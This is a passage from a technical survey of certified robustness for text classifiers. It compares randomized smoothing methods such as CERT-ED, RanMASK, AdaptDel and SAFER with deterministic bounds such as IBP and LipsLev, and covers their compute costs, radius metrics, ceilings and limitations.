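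SAFER doesn't need a first batch of samples to choose a label because Ye and colleagues certify the correct label, which the test set supplies. In deployment, one would have to take the leading label from the same batch used to certify it. Their formula already allows for this with two labels, but with five, a safe version would deduct 0.053 from the lead instead of 0.050.

Huang and colleagues measured the time to certify one text with RoBERTa on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. All methods used 1,000 plus 4,000 copies, and RanMASK and CERT-ED used a rate of 90%. The times are in seconds:

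| Dataset | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| IMDB | 13.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Spam | 13.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| LUN | 14.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| SatNews | 17.8 | 5.8 | – | – |

CERT-ED is about three times faster than RanMASK on average because its copies are shorter. The speedup is smallest on AG News, where the texts are short.

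AdaptDel has a more complicated proof, but computing the radius takes less than 5% of its running time. Huang and colleagues write that their adaptive methods are up to ten times faster than RanMASK, but the times in the table show a speedup of at most 7.5 times. AdaptDel+ also needs a one-off search for its deletion rates, which took 8 to 12 hours per dataset. The search used only 32 plus 256 copies per text, which is reasonable because it only compares settings, and the final certificates use the full number.

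Huang and colleagues estimate 250 A100 hours of certification for CERT-ED and RanMASK together. The times per text add up to about 220 hours for one pass over all five test sets at a rate of 90%, so the estimate probably covers a single rate. Comparing three rates would take about three times as long.

Training over the five datasets took about 12 hours for CERT-ED, 18 for the unprotected classifier and 35 for RanMASK. CERT-ED needed more passes through the data than the unprotected classifier on most datasets, but each pass was two to three times faster because the texts were shorter.

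Attacking the classifiers took by far the most compute, an estimated 200 days of A100 time. On IMDB, TextFooler took an average of 12 seconds per review against the unprotected model, 173 against CERT-ED and 302 against RanMASK. Certification takes much more compute than an ordinary prediction, but here it took far less than the attacks.

### With a large language model as the base classifier

Seferis and colleagues timed the certification of LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, on four A100 GPUs. The copies don't depend on one another, so the GPUs can process many at once. The time stayed at about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies, then rose to 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000.

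At that speed, 5,000 copies would take just over three minutes, or about 13 minutes of total A100 time. That is around 230 times what CERT-ED needs for an IMDB review with RoBERTa. A test set of 1,000 texts would take about 210 A100 hours. This estimate is probably too high for a text classifier, because LLaVA writes a whole answer for each copy, while a classifier only has to produce a label.

For a model behind a paid interface, the number of tokens matters more. Suppose the instructions take 50 tokens and the provider charges one dollar per million tokens. With 90% deletion, each copy of an IMDB review takes about 80 tokens including the instructions, so 5,000 copies cost about $0.40. Masked copies keep their full length, about 290 tokens with the instructions, so 5,000 of them would cost about $1.45. Running all 25,000 test reviews would cost about $10,000 with deletion and $36,000 with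 masking. A prediction from 100 copies would cost about one cent with deletion.

If the model answers in free text, a second model, the judge, has to label each answer, which adds another run per copy. Seferis and colleagues prove for two labels that the bound still holds if the judge errs less than half the time, but their proof assumes that it errs equally often in both directions. Suppose the judge labels a fifth of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake. If 55% of the answers are harmful, 56% will be labeled harmless. It is safer to treat the judge as part of the base classifier, so that the certificate covers the judge's label and not the answer's true label.

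### Using fewer runs

The simplest saving is a smaller sample. For Gaussian noise on images, Seferis and colleagues derive that n copies give about

1 − 1.64 · z/√n

of the average radius that unlimited copies would give, where z is 3.29 for their allowed error of 0.001. They also derive that certified accuracy falls by at most about z/√n on average. In their experiments, 100 copies gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and half of the radius from 10,000. Certified accuracy was about 10% and 15% lower, respectively.

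When the vote is clear, reducing the number of copies shrinks word certificates much less than Gaussian ones. The Gaussian radius grows without limit as the vote share approaches 1, so a slightly lower bound on a high vote share makes the radius much smaller. For a unanimous vote at an error probability of 0.05, going from 5,000 copies to 100 cuts the Gaussian radius by 42%. With 95% of words deleted, the same change reduces the certified radius from 13 words to 12. For text, the loss of certified accuracy is a better guide to the effect of using fewer copies, because it reflects close votes, which suffer from small samples in both settings.

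Stopping early can also reduce the number of copies. Seferis and colleagues mention adaptive methods that draw only as many copies as they need to confirm or rule out a particular radius. Recomputing the ordinary bound after every copy and stopping at the first success isn't valid, because each check adds another chance of a lucky result. A safe version fixes the checks in advance, for example after 100, 1,000 and 5,000 copies, and gives each a third of the allowed error. If the first 100 copies are unanimous, the bound is 0.9599, which is just enough to certify 12 words at 95% deletion. Most clear cases would then need only 100 copies instead of 5,000. It is always safe to give up early on a text that seems impossible to certify, because no certificate is issued.

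Storing the label of each distinct copy lets a program skip repeated copies without changing the vote. At 95% deletion, 5,000 copies of a text with 20 different words include only about 550 distinct copies, so the program would need about 550 runs instead of 5,000.

When very few words remain visible, one can classify every possible copy and skip the sampling. Zeng and colleagues reject this as infeasible and give a figure of 1,860,480 for a 20-word text with five masked words. But that number counts every set of five positions 120 times, once for each order of picking them. There are only 15,504 different masked copies. At the high masking rates that certificates need, the numbers are often smaller still:

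| Text | Visible words | Possible copies |
|---|---|---|
| 19 words, 90% masked | 2 | 171 |
| 38 words, 95% masked | 2 | 703 |
| 40 words, 90% masked | 4 | 91,390 |

In the first two cases, a full count takes fewer runs than the usual sample and gives the exact vote share, so the certificate holds with certainty. A full count also removes sampling error when checking every set of edited positions, as described in the section on masking, so it may certify more edits than the standard formula.

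Random deletion can leave any number of words, so a full count would include every subset of the text. Classifying only the likely copies still gives a lower bound on a label's share of the vote if all other copies are counted against it. For a 20-word text at 95% deletion, the 1,351 copies with at most three words have a total probability of 98.4%. If they all get the same label, that label's share is at least 0.984. This bound is certain, and it is higher than the one from 100 unanimous random copies, which holds only at a chosen confidence level.

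## Reading a certified radius counted in edited words

A radius of 3 means that the smoothed classifier will return the same label even if an attacker replaces any three words of the text with anything. The guarantee holds even if the attacker studies the classifier before choosing the words, and "excellent" can become "dreadful", "exce11ent" or a web address. If the certificate comes from random deletion, the three edits can be any mix of substitutions, insertions and deletions. The guarantee does not cover a fourth edit, although the label may well stay the same.

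The defender often has only the received text, which someone may already have altered. Because distance is symmetric, a certified radius of 3 around the received text also covers the original if the attacker edited at most three words. The classifier would then have given the original the same label.

### Summaries over a test set

Papers reduce thousands of radii to a few numbers. The five test texts from the first section, two of which the classifier mislabels, show how these numbers behave once the texts have lengths:

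| Text | Words | Radius | Share of words | Texts covered (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10% | 5.7 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 5% | 12.3 |
| C | 20 | 3 | 15% | 17.2 |
| D and E | any | wrong label | – | – |
| Median of all five | | 1 | 5% | 5.7 |

Certified accuracy is 60% at a radius of 1 and 40% at a radius of 2. The median certified radius is therefore 1, the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. Zeng and colleagues give a misclassified text a radius of minus infinity, which puts it below every certified text. Leaving out D and E would raise the median from 1 to 2.

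Zeng and colleagues also introduced the *median certified rate*, the median of each text's radius divided by its length. It can come from a different text than the median radius does, as in the example, where the median rate comes from text B and the median radius from text A. Their best median rates are 11.8% of the words on AG News and 10% on SST2. Their radii are probably one word too high, in which case the SST2 rate should be about half as large.

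*AdaptDel* (Huang et al.) gives misclassified texts a radius of 0. This is necessary for computing a mean, but it scores a wrong answer the same as a correct answer without protection. On Yelp, for example, CERT-ED has a mean radius of 0.75 and an accuracy of 58.6%, so its mean radius over correctly classified reviews is about 1.3.

A median of 0 is ambiguous for the same reason. On AG News, CERT-ED has a median radius of 0 at deletion rates of both 50% and 99%. At 50%, it labels 94.8% of the news items correctly but deletes too little text to certify anything. At 99%, it mislabels three quarters of them.

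The strangest median is the radius of 2 that Huang and colleagues list, with a log-cardinality of 9.40, for the RanMASK classifier that collapsed on IMDB. Both figures are consistent with averaging the values for two middle reviews, a misclassified one with a radius of 0 and a four-word one with a radius of 4. At a masking rate of 95%, a four-word review has no visible words, so the certificate covers every possible four-word text. The logarithm of the number of such texts is 18.80, twice the listed 9.40. The median of 2 may therefore not be the radius of any review near the middle.

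The *AdaptDel* paper also reports a distance between the distribution of the radii and that of the text lengths, after putting both on the same scale. A small distance is meant to show that radii adapt to length. On spam, it is 0.57 for CERT-ED and 0.14 for AdaptDel+. However, the distance doesn't depend on which radius belongs to which text, so it would be just as small if the shortest emails had the largest radii.

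Plotting certified accuracy against the radius avoids most of these problems. Huang and colleagues do this and write that a single number loses critical information.

### Counting the texts inside a radius

The *certified cardinality* is the number of different texts that a certificate covers. For a text of n words, a vocabulary of V words and a radius of r replacements, it is

Σ C(n, i) · (V − 1)ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r.

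Huang and colleagues use V = 50,265, the size of RoBERTa's vocabulary. For a 38-word text and a radius of 3, there are 8,436 ways to choose three positions and 50,264³ ways to fill them, which makes about 1.07 × 10^18 texts. Texts with fewer than three replacements add almost nothing to this total.

A synonym certificate for a 20-word text with five options per word, counting the original, covers 5^20 texts, or about 10^14. A certified radius of 3 on the same text covers about 1.4 × 10^17. Neither set contains the other, because the synonym certificate allows all 20 words to change and the radius allows replacements from outside the synonym table. The two sets share only 76,081 texts, those in which at most three words are replaced, all by listed synonyms.

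The larger set may not be more useful, because almost all of its texts are nonsense. If each word had only ten replacements that made sense to a reader, about 8.5 million of the 10^18 texts around the 38-word item would be sensible.

Cardinality also makes small differences in radius look large. For a 228-word email, each extra word of radius multiplies the cardinality by about a million. The 30 orders of magnitude that Huang and colleagues report for AdaptDel therefore correspond to about five words. CERT-ED's advantage over RanMASK on SatNews, a factor of up to 10^10 at the same certified accuracy, corresponds to less than two words.

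The number of texts a certificate covers was meant to compare certificates for different distances, but it gives little weight to insertions and deletions. An exact count for edit distance takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues use a lower bound, based on the text with the fewest neighbours, which is one word repeated. For 38 words and a radius of 3, the bound is about 5 × 10^18, less than five times the number for replacements alone. They estimate that the true number is about ten times the bound. Someone worried about inserted words would value this protection far more than the count reflects.

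The vocabulary size is an assumption about the attacker. With 5,000 words instead of 50,265, the count for the 38-word item falls by a factor of about a thousand, although the certificate is the same. The certificate also covers replacements from outside any vocabulary, such as misspellings, so the number of texts it covers has no natural limit.

### The ceiling set by the rate

As with masking, the deletion rate p_del limits the radius even for a perfect base classifier. At worst, r replaced words lower a unanimous vote to p_del^r. This must stay above one half, so the radius must be smaller than

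log(1/2) / log(p_del).

At 80% deletion, for example, this is 3.1, so the ceiling is 3. The table sets the ceilings beside the median radii that Huang and colleagues measured with CERT-ED:

| Deletion rate | Ceiling | AG News | IMDB | Spam | LUN | SatNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
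| 99% | 68 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 19 | 16 |

On spam, the median radius is at the ceiling for rates of 80% and 90%. More than half of the emails have the largest radius the rate allows, so a better classifier could not raise the median. Masking has the same ceiling of 6 for texts of that length, so the equal medians of RanMASK and CERT-ED on spam and LUN at 90% are uninformative.

At 95% deletion, the ceiling more than doubles, but the median radius for spam rises only from 6 to 10. A radius of 10 requires a vote share above 0.90, and a radius of 11 requires one above 0.93, so the typical email's vote share is between those values, down from above 0.97 at 90% deletion. From 95% on, the base classifier's difficulty with the shorter copies limits the radius.

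A large radius can also come from a poor classifier. On IMDB, raising the rate from 90% to 99% triples the median radius to 6, but accuracy falls from 88.3% to 68.0%. At the 99% rate, the median review has a vote share of only about 0.56. A radius should therefore always appear with the rate and the clean accuracy.

The ceiling does not grow with the text, so it covers a smaller share of longer texts. Six words are about 16% of a 38-word news item and 2.6% of a 228-word email. AdaptDel removes this disadvantage by keeping about the same number of words in each copy, whatever the text's length. If it keeps k words on average, the ceiling is about 0.69/k of the text's words. It keeps 23 words from long IMDB reviews, so the ceiling for them is about 3%.

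### What counts as one word

The radius in these experiments counts words separated by spaces, because the random deletion removes whole words. RoBERTa splits each copy into smaller pieces, called subword tokens, only after the deletion.

| Change | Edits |
|---|---|
| "movie" to "m0vie" | 1 |
| "movie" to "movie!" | 1 |
| "good" to "not-worth-the-price-of-a-ticket" | 1 |
| "worthwhile" to "worth while" | 2 |
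| "two hours" to "twohours" | 2 |
| "free" to "f r e e" | 4 |

In a radius counted in words, a misspelled word counts as one edit, however badly it is misspelled. RoBERTa may split "m0vie" into several tokens, so the same misspelling could count as several edits if the smoothing distribution deleted tokens instead of words. A radius of 3 words is therefore a different guarantee from a radius of 3 tokens. The radii of about two discussed earlier for language-model safety detectors count tokens.

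An attacker can also insert a whole sentence with one edit by joining its words with hyphens instead of spaces. The certificate covers this because a single deletion removes the whole string.

Splitting a word in two with a space counts as a replacement plus an insertion, so it uses up two edits of a deletion certificate and voids a masking certificate. A spammer who writes ten words with a space after every letter makes dozens of edits, although a person can still read the message easily. CERT-ED can count edits in characters instead, which makes an added space one edit, but replacing a five-letter word may then take five edits.

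### Two words that reverse a review

A certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same, but some edits change the correct label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit test texts slightly so that the correct label changes. One example is a negative 35-word film review whose author was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end. Replacing two words, "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy", makes the review positive.

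Suppose a smoothed classifier correctly labels the original as negative and certifies that label at a radius of 2. The positive version differs from the original by two words, so the certificate proves that the classifier mislabels it as negative.

The two versions cannot both have a certified radius of 1. The mixed version, in which an amused author feels sick, is one word away from each, so it would have to be both negative and positive. In general, if two texts are d edits apart and the classifier gives them different labels, their radii must add up to less than d. A classifier that labels both reviews correctly can therefore certify at most one of them at a radius of 1, and the other only at 0.

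Such an error can arise under the voting rule. At a deletion rate of 90%, both words are missing from 81% of the copies. Certifying two edits requires enough "negative" votes that those from these copies alone make up more than half of all votes. The base classifier must therefore label at least 62% of these copies as negative without seeing either word. It must rely on something that is also present in the positive version, perhaps the mention of a bad review in the paper. A classifier that relied only on the two decisive words would give the review no certificate.

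### Evidence from images and text

Researchers on image classifiers call this problem *excessive invariance*. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) shows a set of images that all get exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities from a network trained on ImageNet. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training a network to resist small changes can make the problem worse.

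Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits. Its certified accuracy was 87% against changes of up to 0.4 in the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within this limit so that people would read them as a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automatic procedure and only 12% of those altered by hand.

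The underlying difficulty is how distance is measured. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with a task if every text or image is closer to all those with the same true label than to any with a different label. Counting edited words fails this test. Replacing all 20 words of a review with synonyms gives a distance of 20 and leaves the verdict unchanged, whereas inserting "not" can reverse it at a distance of 1. A radius large enough to cover such harmless rewordings therefore also includes edits that reverse the verdict.

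They also proved that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task perfectly. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any new input by finding the nearest example. A better word distance is therefore unlikely to remove the problem completely.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured both kinds of failure for text in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using random synonym replacements as SAFER does. One attack used synonyms to try to change the model's answer. The other replaced one word with an antonym and succeeded if the model kept its answer.

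| Model and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Synonym attack succeeds (%) | Antonym attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |

The ordinary models were already poor at detecting antonyms, and SAFER training made them somewhat worse, with little change in clean accuracy. Some antonyms do not change the correct answer, so the absolute failure rates are probably too high, but this applies equally to both kinds of training. The experiment seems to have tested the trained networks directly, without a vote over random copies of the input, so it is evidence about the training and only indirectly about certificates.

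The trade-off does not seem to affect every defence. A conventional method that trains on attacked texts lowered the success rate of synonym attacks to about 20% and barely changed the rate for antonym attacks. Chen, Ji and Evans also trained models to separate each text from an antonym version of it. For BERT, this lowered the success rate of antonym attacks to about 35%, but synonym attacks then succeeded about 26% of the time. The method also gives no certificate.

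### The reply that such texts are not attacks

Zeng and colleagues define adversarial examples to exclude texts whose meaning has changed. An altered text qualifies only if it differs from the original in at most d words and also satisfies a similarity constraint, meant to keep the true label the same. A text that people would label differently, or are unsure how to label, doesn't count, so the claim doesn't cover the reversed film review.

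This makes the definition of robustness consistent, but it doesn't change what the classifier does. The certifying algorithm never computes the similarity, and the proof guarantees the same label for every text within the radius, so the reversed review still gets the wrong label.

The reply is stronger in security tasks than it first appears, because an attacker usually has to preserve the message. For example, a spammer gains nothing by getting an advertisement past a filter if the edits stop it from advertising anything.

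But an attacker can also start from a harmless email. Suppose the filter certifies "Please pay the invoice to our usual account" as legitimate at a radius of 1. Changing "usual" to "new" can turn the email into a fraud, and the certificate guarantees that the filter will let it through. For such tasks, a large radius is desirable only for the harmful class. The lower voting threshold for malware in *RS-Del* is a step in this direction.

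A defender can test for the problem with pairs like those of Gardner and colleagues, who edited 588 film reviews in about 70 hours. For each pair, the defender certifies the original and counts the edits between the two versions. If the count is within the radius, the classifier is certain to mislabel one of them, and the defender doesn't need to run it on the edited version.

### How often a small radius includes a reversal

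The two-word example is not typical of long reviews. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) examined 76 IMDB reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict. The editors changed 14.9% of the words on average, or about 30 words in a 200-word review. People who edit for a natural result may change more words than necessary, so the shortest possible reversal is often smaller. Even so, a radius of 2 or 3 probably includes a real reversal for only a minority of long reviews.

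Changing a word or two is much more likely to change the correct label of a short text than a long one. An SST2 sentence has about 19 words, and one adjective often determines its sentiment. For example, changing "worthwhile" to "worthless" reverses the sentiment of "A worthwhile way to spend two hours." A classifier that labels both versions correctly must have a radius of 0 for each. The reported median radius of two words on SST2 is therefore not clearly a good result, and even a radius of one word may be too large for a large share of the sentences.

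Topic is usually spread over more words than sentiment is. MiCE, a program by Ross and colleagues, searches for small, fluent edits that change a classifier's answer. It changed 17.3% of the words in IMDB reviews and 26.1% in newsgroup posts on six topics. The difference is in the expected direction, although an edit that changes the classifier's label may not change the true one, and MiCE doesn't always find the smallest edit.

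Huang and colleagues also contrast sentiment, which may depend on one adjective, with fake news, which typically depends on features of the whole text. Their results fit this contrast. At 95% deletion, the median radius was 10 words for spam and unreliable news but only 3 for film reviews of similar length. A small radius on a sentiment task may therefore be a property of the task, in which case researchers should not try to increase it by building a better classifier.

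### Radii against the size of attacks

Some published attacks are small enough for these certificates to cover, such as the two-word insertion into a spam email described in the first section. The examples that Zeng and colleagues print change one or two words in sentences of seven or eight words, but the evolutionary attack by Singh and colleagues replaced about four words in each 20-word review.

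At the same proportion, an attacker would change about 8 words of an average AG News item and 46 of an average spam email. CERT-ED's median radii at 90% deletion are 3 and 6, respectively. A better classifier could not raise them to 8 and 46, because both numbers exceed the largest radius that can be certified at that deletion rate.

Under this ceiling, a majority vote can certify a text against changes to a share s of its words only if the copies, which have words deleted or masked, keep no more than about 0.69/s words on average. That is about seven words if a tenth of the text can change and three or four if a fifth can, whatever the text's length. Few classifiers could judge a 228-word email from three random words, so the vote cannot realistically certify against attacks of this size.

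An attack that changes more words than the radius may still fail. Huang and colleagues took texts that had already fooled an unprotected model and gave them to CERT-ED at 90% deletion. On AG News, CERT-ED correctly labelled 89.7% of the texts altered by TextFooler, compared with 94.2% of the originals. When TextFooler could query CERT-ED itself, accuracy fell to 56.1%. Any of these attacks that succeeded on a text with a valid radius of 3 must have changed at least four words.

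## Choosing between random smoothing and deterministic bounds

A smoothing certificate uses only the classifier's votes, while a deterministic certificate uses the network's weights to calculate a lower bound on the worst score that any permitted edit could cause. If the right label still wins at that bound, the proof is complete without sampling or a confidence level. However, the bound may be far below the true worst score.

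### Pushing a box through the network

Jia and colleagues introduced interval bound propagation to text at about the same time as Huang, Stanforth and colleagues did in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019).

A text network first turns each word into a vector. For each position, IBP takes the vectors of the word and its permitted synonyms and records the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These limits form a box that contains all the vectors. IBP then computes limits for each layer from the limits of the layer before:

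- For the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. The upper limit works the other way round.
- For a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it applies the ReLU to both limits.

Suppose "good" has the vector (2, 1) and its only synonym, "great", has (3, 2). The box allows x₁ from 2 to 3 and x₂ from 1 to 2. A small network computes

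h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4), score = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.75,

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Both words pass, with scores of 2.75 for "good" and 1.75 for "great".

IBP bounds x₁ − x₂ between 2 − 2 = 0 and 3 − 1 = 2, so h₁ is between 0 and 2. It bounds x₁ + x₂ − 4 between −1 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1. The lowest score these bounds allow is 0 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, so IBP gives no certificate.

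The bound loses one point because the box contains vectors that belong to no word, including (2, 2), which has the lowest score in the box, 0.75. It loses another point because IBP combines h₁ = 0, which occurs only at (2, 2), with h₂ = 1, which occurs only at (3, 2). Every further layer can add losses of the second kind, so the bounds usually get worse with depth.

### Why the network must train against the bound

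Training can move the vectors. If "great" were at (2.5, 1.5), the box would shrink and the lower limit would rise from −0.25 to 1.75, enough for a certificate. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to minimise

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper limit on the loss,

where the upper limit comes from IBP and κ sets its weight. They start with small boxes and enlarge them gradually, because using the full size from the start reduced certified accuracy by 5 percentage points. The results for a convolutional network on IMDB, in per cent, show how much depends on the training:

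| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random synonym replacements | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Against the IBP bound | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The true worst-case accuracy of the second network could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. For the third, the bound is close to the accuracy under attack, so a sharper analysis of that network could improve the bound only slightly.

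In exchange, clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. More of the loss therefore seems to come from requiring the network to classify every point in the boxes correctly than from its size.

The word vectors are especially important. Jia and colleagues pass pretrained vectors through a trainable layer and draw the boxes around its output. When they used the pretrained vectors directly, or drew the boxes before the trainable layer, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2%. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found a similar effect without special training. Adjusting the vectors to bring synonyms closer together allowed IBP to verify up to 33.2% more of the examples.

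### When the attacker can change only a few words

A separate box at each position lets the attacker replace every word at once. For an attacker limited to δ replacements, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues use a tighter shape. They list every text with a single replacement and multiply its difference from the original by δ. A text with δ replacements is the average of δ of these scaled texts, so it lies inside the shape they span.

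The program passes the exaggerated texts through the first layer, takes the smallest and largest values, and continues with ordinary intervals. This works only if the list of single replacements is short enough to process. If any word in the vocabulary can appear, a 40-word text has about two million single replacements.

They also checked small sets of edits exhaustively, which gives the exact worst-case accuracy. The table shows clean accuracy, then exact worst-case accuracy, in per cent. SST is the collection of film-review sentences that SST2 comes from. A typo replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

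| Training | SST, 3 synonyms | SST, 3 typos | AG News, 2 typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 10.3 | 89.5 / 65.1 |
| On attacked texts | 85.0 / 74.6 | 79.0 / 25.8 | 90.5 / 81.6 |
| Against the IBP bound | 81.7 / 76.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 | 87.6 / 87.1 |

Training against the bound helped greatly for three typos, but for three synonyms it gained only 1.9 points over training on attacked texts and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points. The typo results also show that testing with an attack can greatly overstate robustness. The network trained on attacked texts kept 74.9% accuracy under the test attack, but its exact robust accuracy was 25.8%.

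Exhaustive checking deserves more attention. No SST sentence had more than 5,136 variants with up to three synonym replacements, fewer than the 6,000 copies that RanMASK classifies for one certificate. Checking every variant therefore takes no more computation than smoothing, gives an exact result, and works with any classifier without retraining. With three typos, however, the largest set of variants had 1,436,026 texts.

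### Tighter bounds for transformers

IBP forgets that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same input. A *linear relaxation* keeps each hidden value between two linear functions of the input instead of between two numbers, so that terms can cancel. In the example, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ throughout the box, and h₂ is at most (x₁ + x₂ − 3)/2. Substituting these gives

score ≥ 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 2.25,

which is lowest at (2, 2), where it is 0.25. That is enough for a certificate.

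A *zonotope* represents uncertain values as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. Both words in the example lie on the line x₁ = 2.5 + 0.5e, x₂ = 1.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1. Since e cancels in x₁ − x₂, the difference is exactly 1, and the lowest score is 1.75, the true value.

Transformers such as BERT need a further step because their attention layers multiply values that all depend on the text. Shi and colleagues designed linear bounds for these products in 2020, and Bonaert and colleagues used zonotopes in 2021, according to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026).

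If two factors q and k both lie between −1 and 1, their product is at most q − k + 1 and also at most k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, the first formula gives 3, and the second gives −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two formulas' values swap. Shi and colleagues always use the first type of bound. Liu and colleagues use a weighted average of the two, which is still linear. They either choose between the two bounds by a simple rule or search for the best weights across the whole network.

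In six-layer transformers, the search certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as the older method did, but it took an average of 973.5 seconds per task on SST, compared with 11.4 for the older method. The simple rule took 12.6 seconds and certified a radius up to 1.8 times as large. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT, the search increased the radius by a factor of up to about 2.7 and took 281 seconds on SST.

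These radii measure distance from the vector of a single word, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region they cover may contain few meaningful words. A radius 3.6 times as large may therefore not cover any additional synonyms. Checking this would require measuring the distance from the original word's vector to each synonym's vector. The tests also change only one word, so they are much narrower than those of SAFER or IBP.

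In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) explains part of the remaining slack. Methods that bound one operation at a time add up separate worst cases that may never occur together, as happened with h₁ and h₂. Ataei jointly bounds the operations of an attention head, which is one of the parallel units in an attention layer. These joint bounds were tighter than linear bounds on every head of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

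Ataei also proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard when the vectors vary within boxes, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. When the attacker instead chooses from a list of permitted token replacements, as in text, the exact worst case for one head can be computed efficiently. This is encouraging, but a certificate for a classifier would have to combine many heads and layers.

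### Character edits in a single pass

IBP needs inputs of fixed length, so it has no natural way to handle insertions. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) handle them in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* with LipsLev, which bounds how much inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change the difference between two labels' scores. If this bound is G and the winning label leads by g, the certified radius is g/G, rounded down. For example, a lead of 2.7 and a bound of 1 give a radius of 2 character edits.

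The limit G is a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. LipsLev computes one for each layer and multiplies them. Between layers, the text is a sequence of vectors, so the method needs a version of edit distance for vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's length to the distance, and replacing one adds the distance between the old and new vectors.

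The convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and adds up the results. Inserting a character shifts the text after it, but the shifted text still contributes the same amount to the sum. The insertion changes the results only at the few positions where a filter overlaps the new character.

Training has to keep G small here too. On SST2 validation sentences, ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 86% to 89% but no certificates. Fixing the limit for every layer at 1 gave some certificates, but clean accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%.

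Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LipsLev with an adapted form of IBP and with an exhaustive check of all single-character edits. They trained three versions of each network, which differ in how they measure the length of a vector. The table gives the version with the best clean accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One edit, exhaustive | One edit, IBP | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, LipsLev |
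|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST2 | 70.0 | 48.8 | 16.1 | 14.6 | 0.7 |
| Fake-News | 100.0 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 68.7 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

LipsLev took less than 0.02 seconds per text, but its bound is loose, and on IMDB it certified only about half as many reviews as IBP. IBP was slower than the exhaustive check, so there was little reason to use it in this test. The exhaustive check took between 4 seconds for SST2 and 16 minutes for Fake-News. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles.

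The networks have a single convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why LipsLev doesn't extend easily to transformers: changing a character can alter how the tokenizer splits the text, transformers perform poorly on character-level input, and attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. A review of such networks, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), still describes LipsLev as a first step for language.

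CERT-ED appears to do better than LipsLev at certifying against single-character edits, although it measures edits in words. One character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so a CERT-ED radius of 2 covers any single-character edit. At 80% deletion, CERT-ED classifies at least half of the AG News test items correctly with a radius of 2 or more, and its clean accuracy is 93.3%. LipsLev certifies 38.8% of items, with a clean accuracy of 74.8%. Most of CERT-ED's advantage probably comes from its base classifier, RoBERTa, which is far stronger than LipsLev's one-layer network, but only the smoothing method can use RoBERTa here.

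### The same task with both methods

The best-known direct comparison is in *SAFER*. Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word with a listed synonym and measured certified accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Base model | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, method of Jia and colleagues | Convolutional | 79.74 | 14.00 |
| IBP, method of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues | Convolutional | 78.74 | 12.36 |
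| SAFER | Convolutional | 81.16 | 24.92 |
| SAFER | Character-level convolutional | 82.03 | – |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35 | – |

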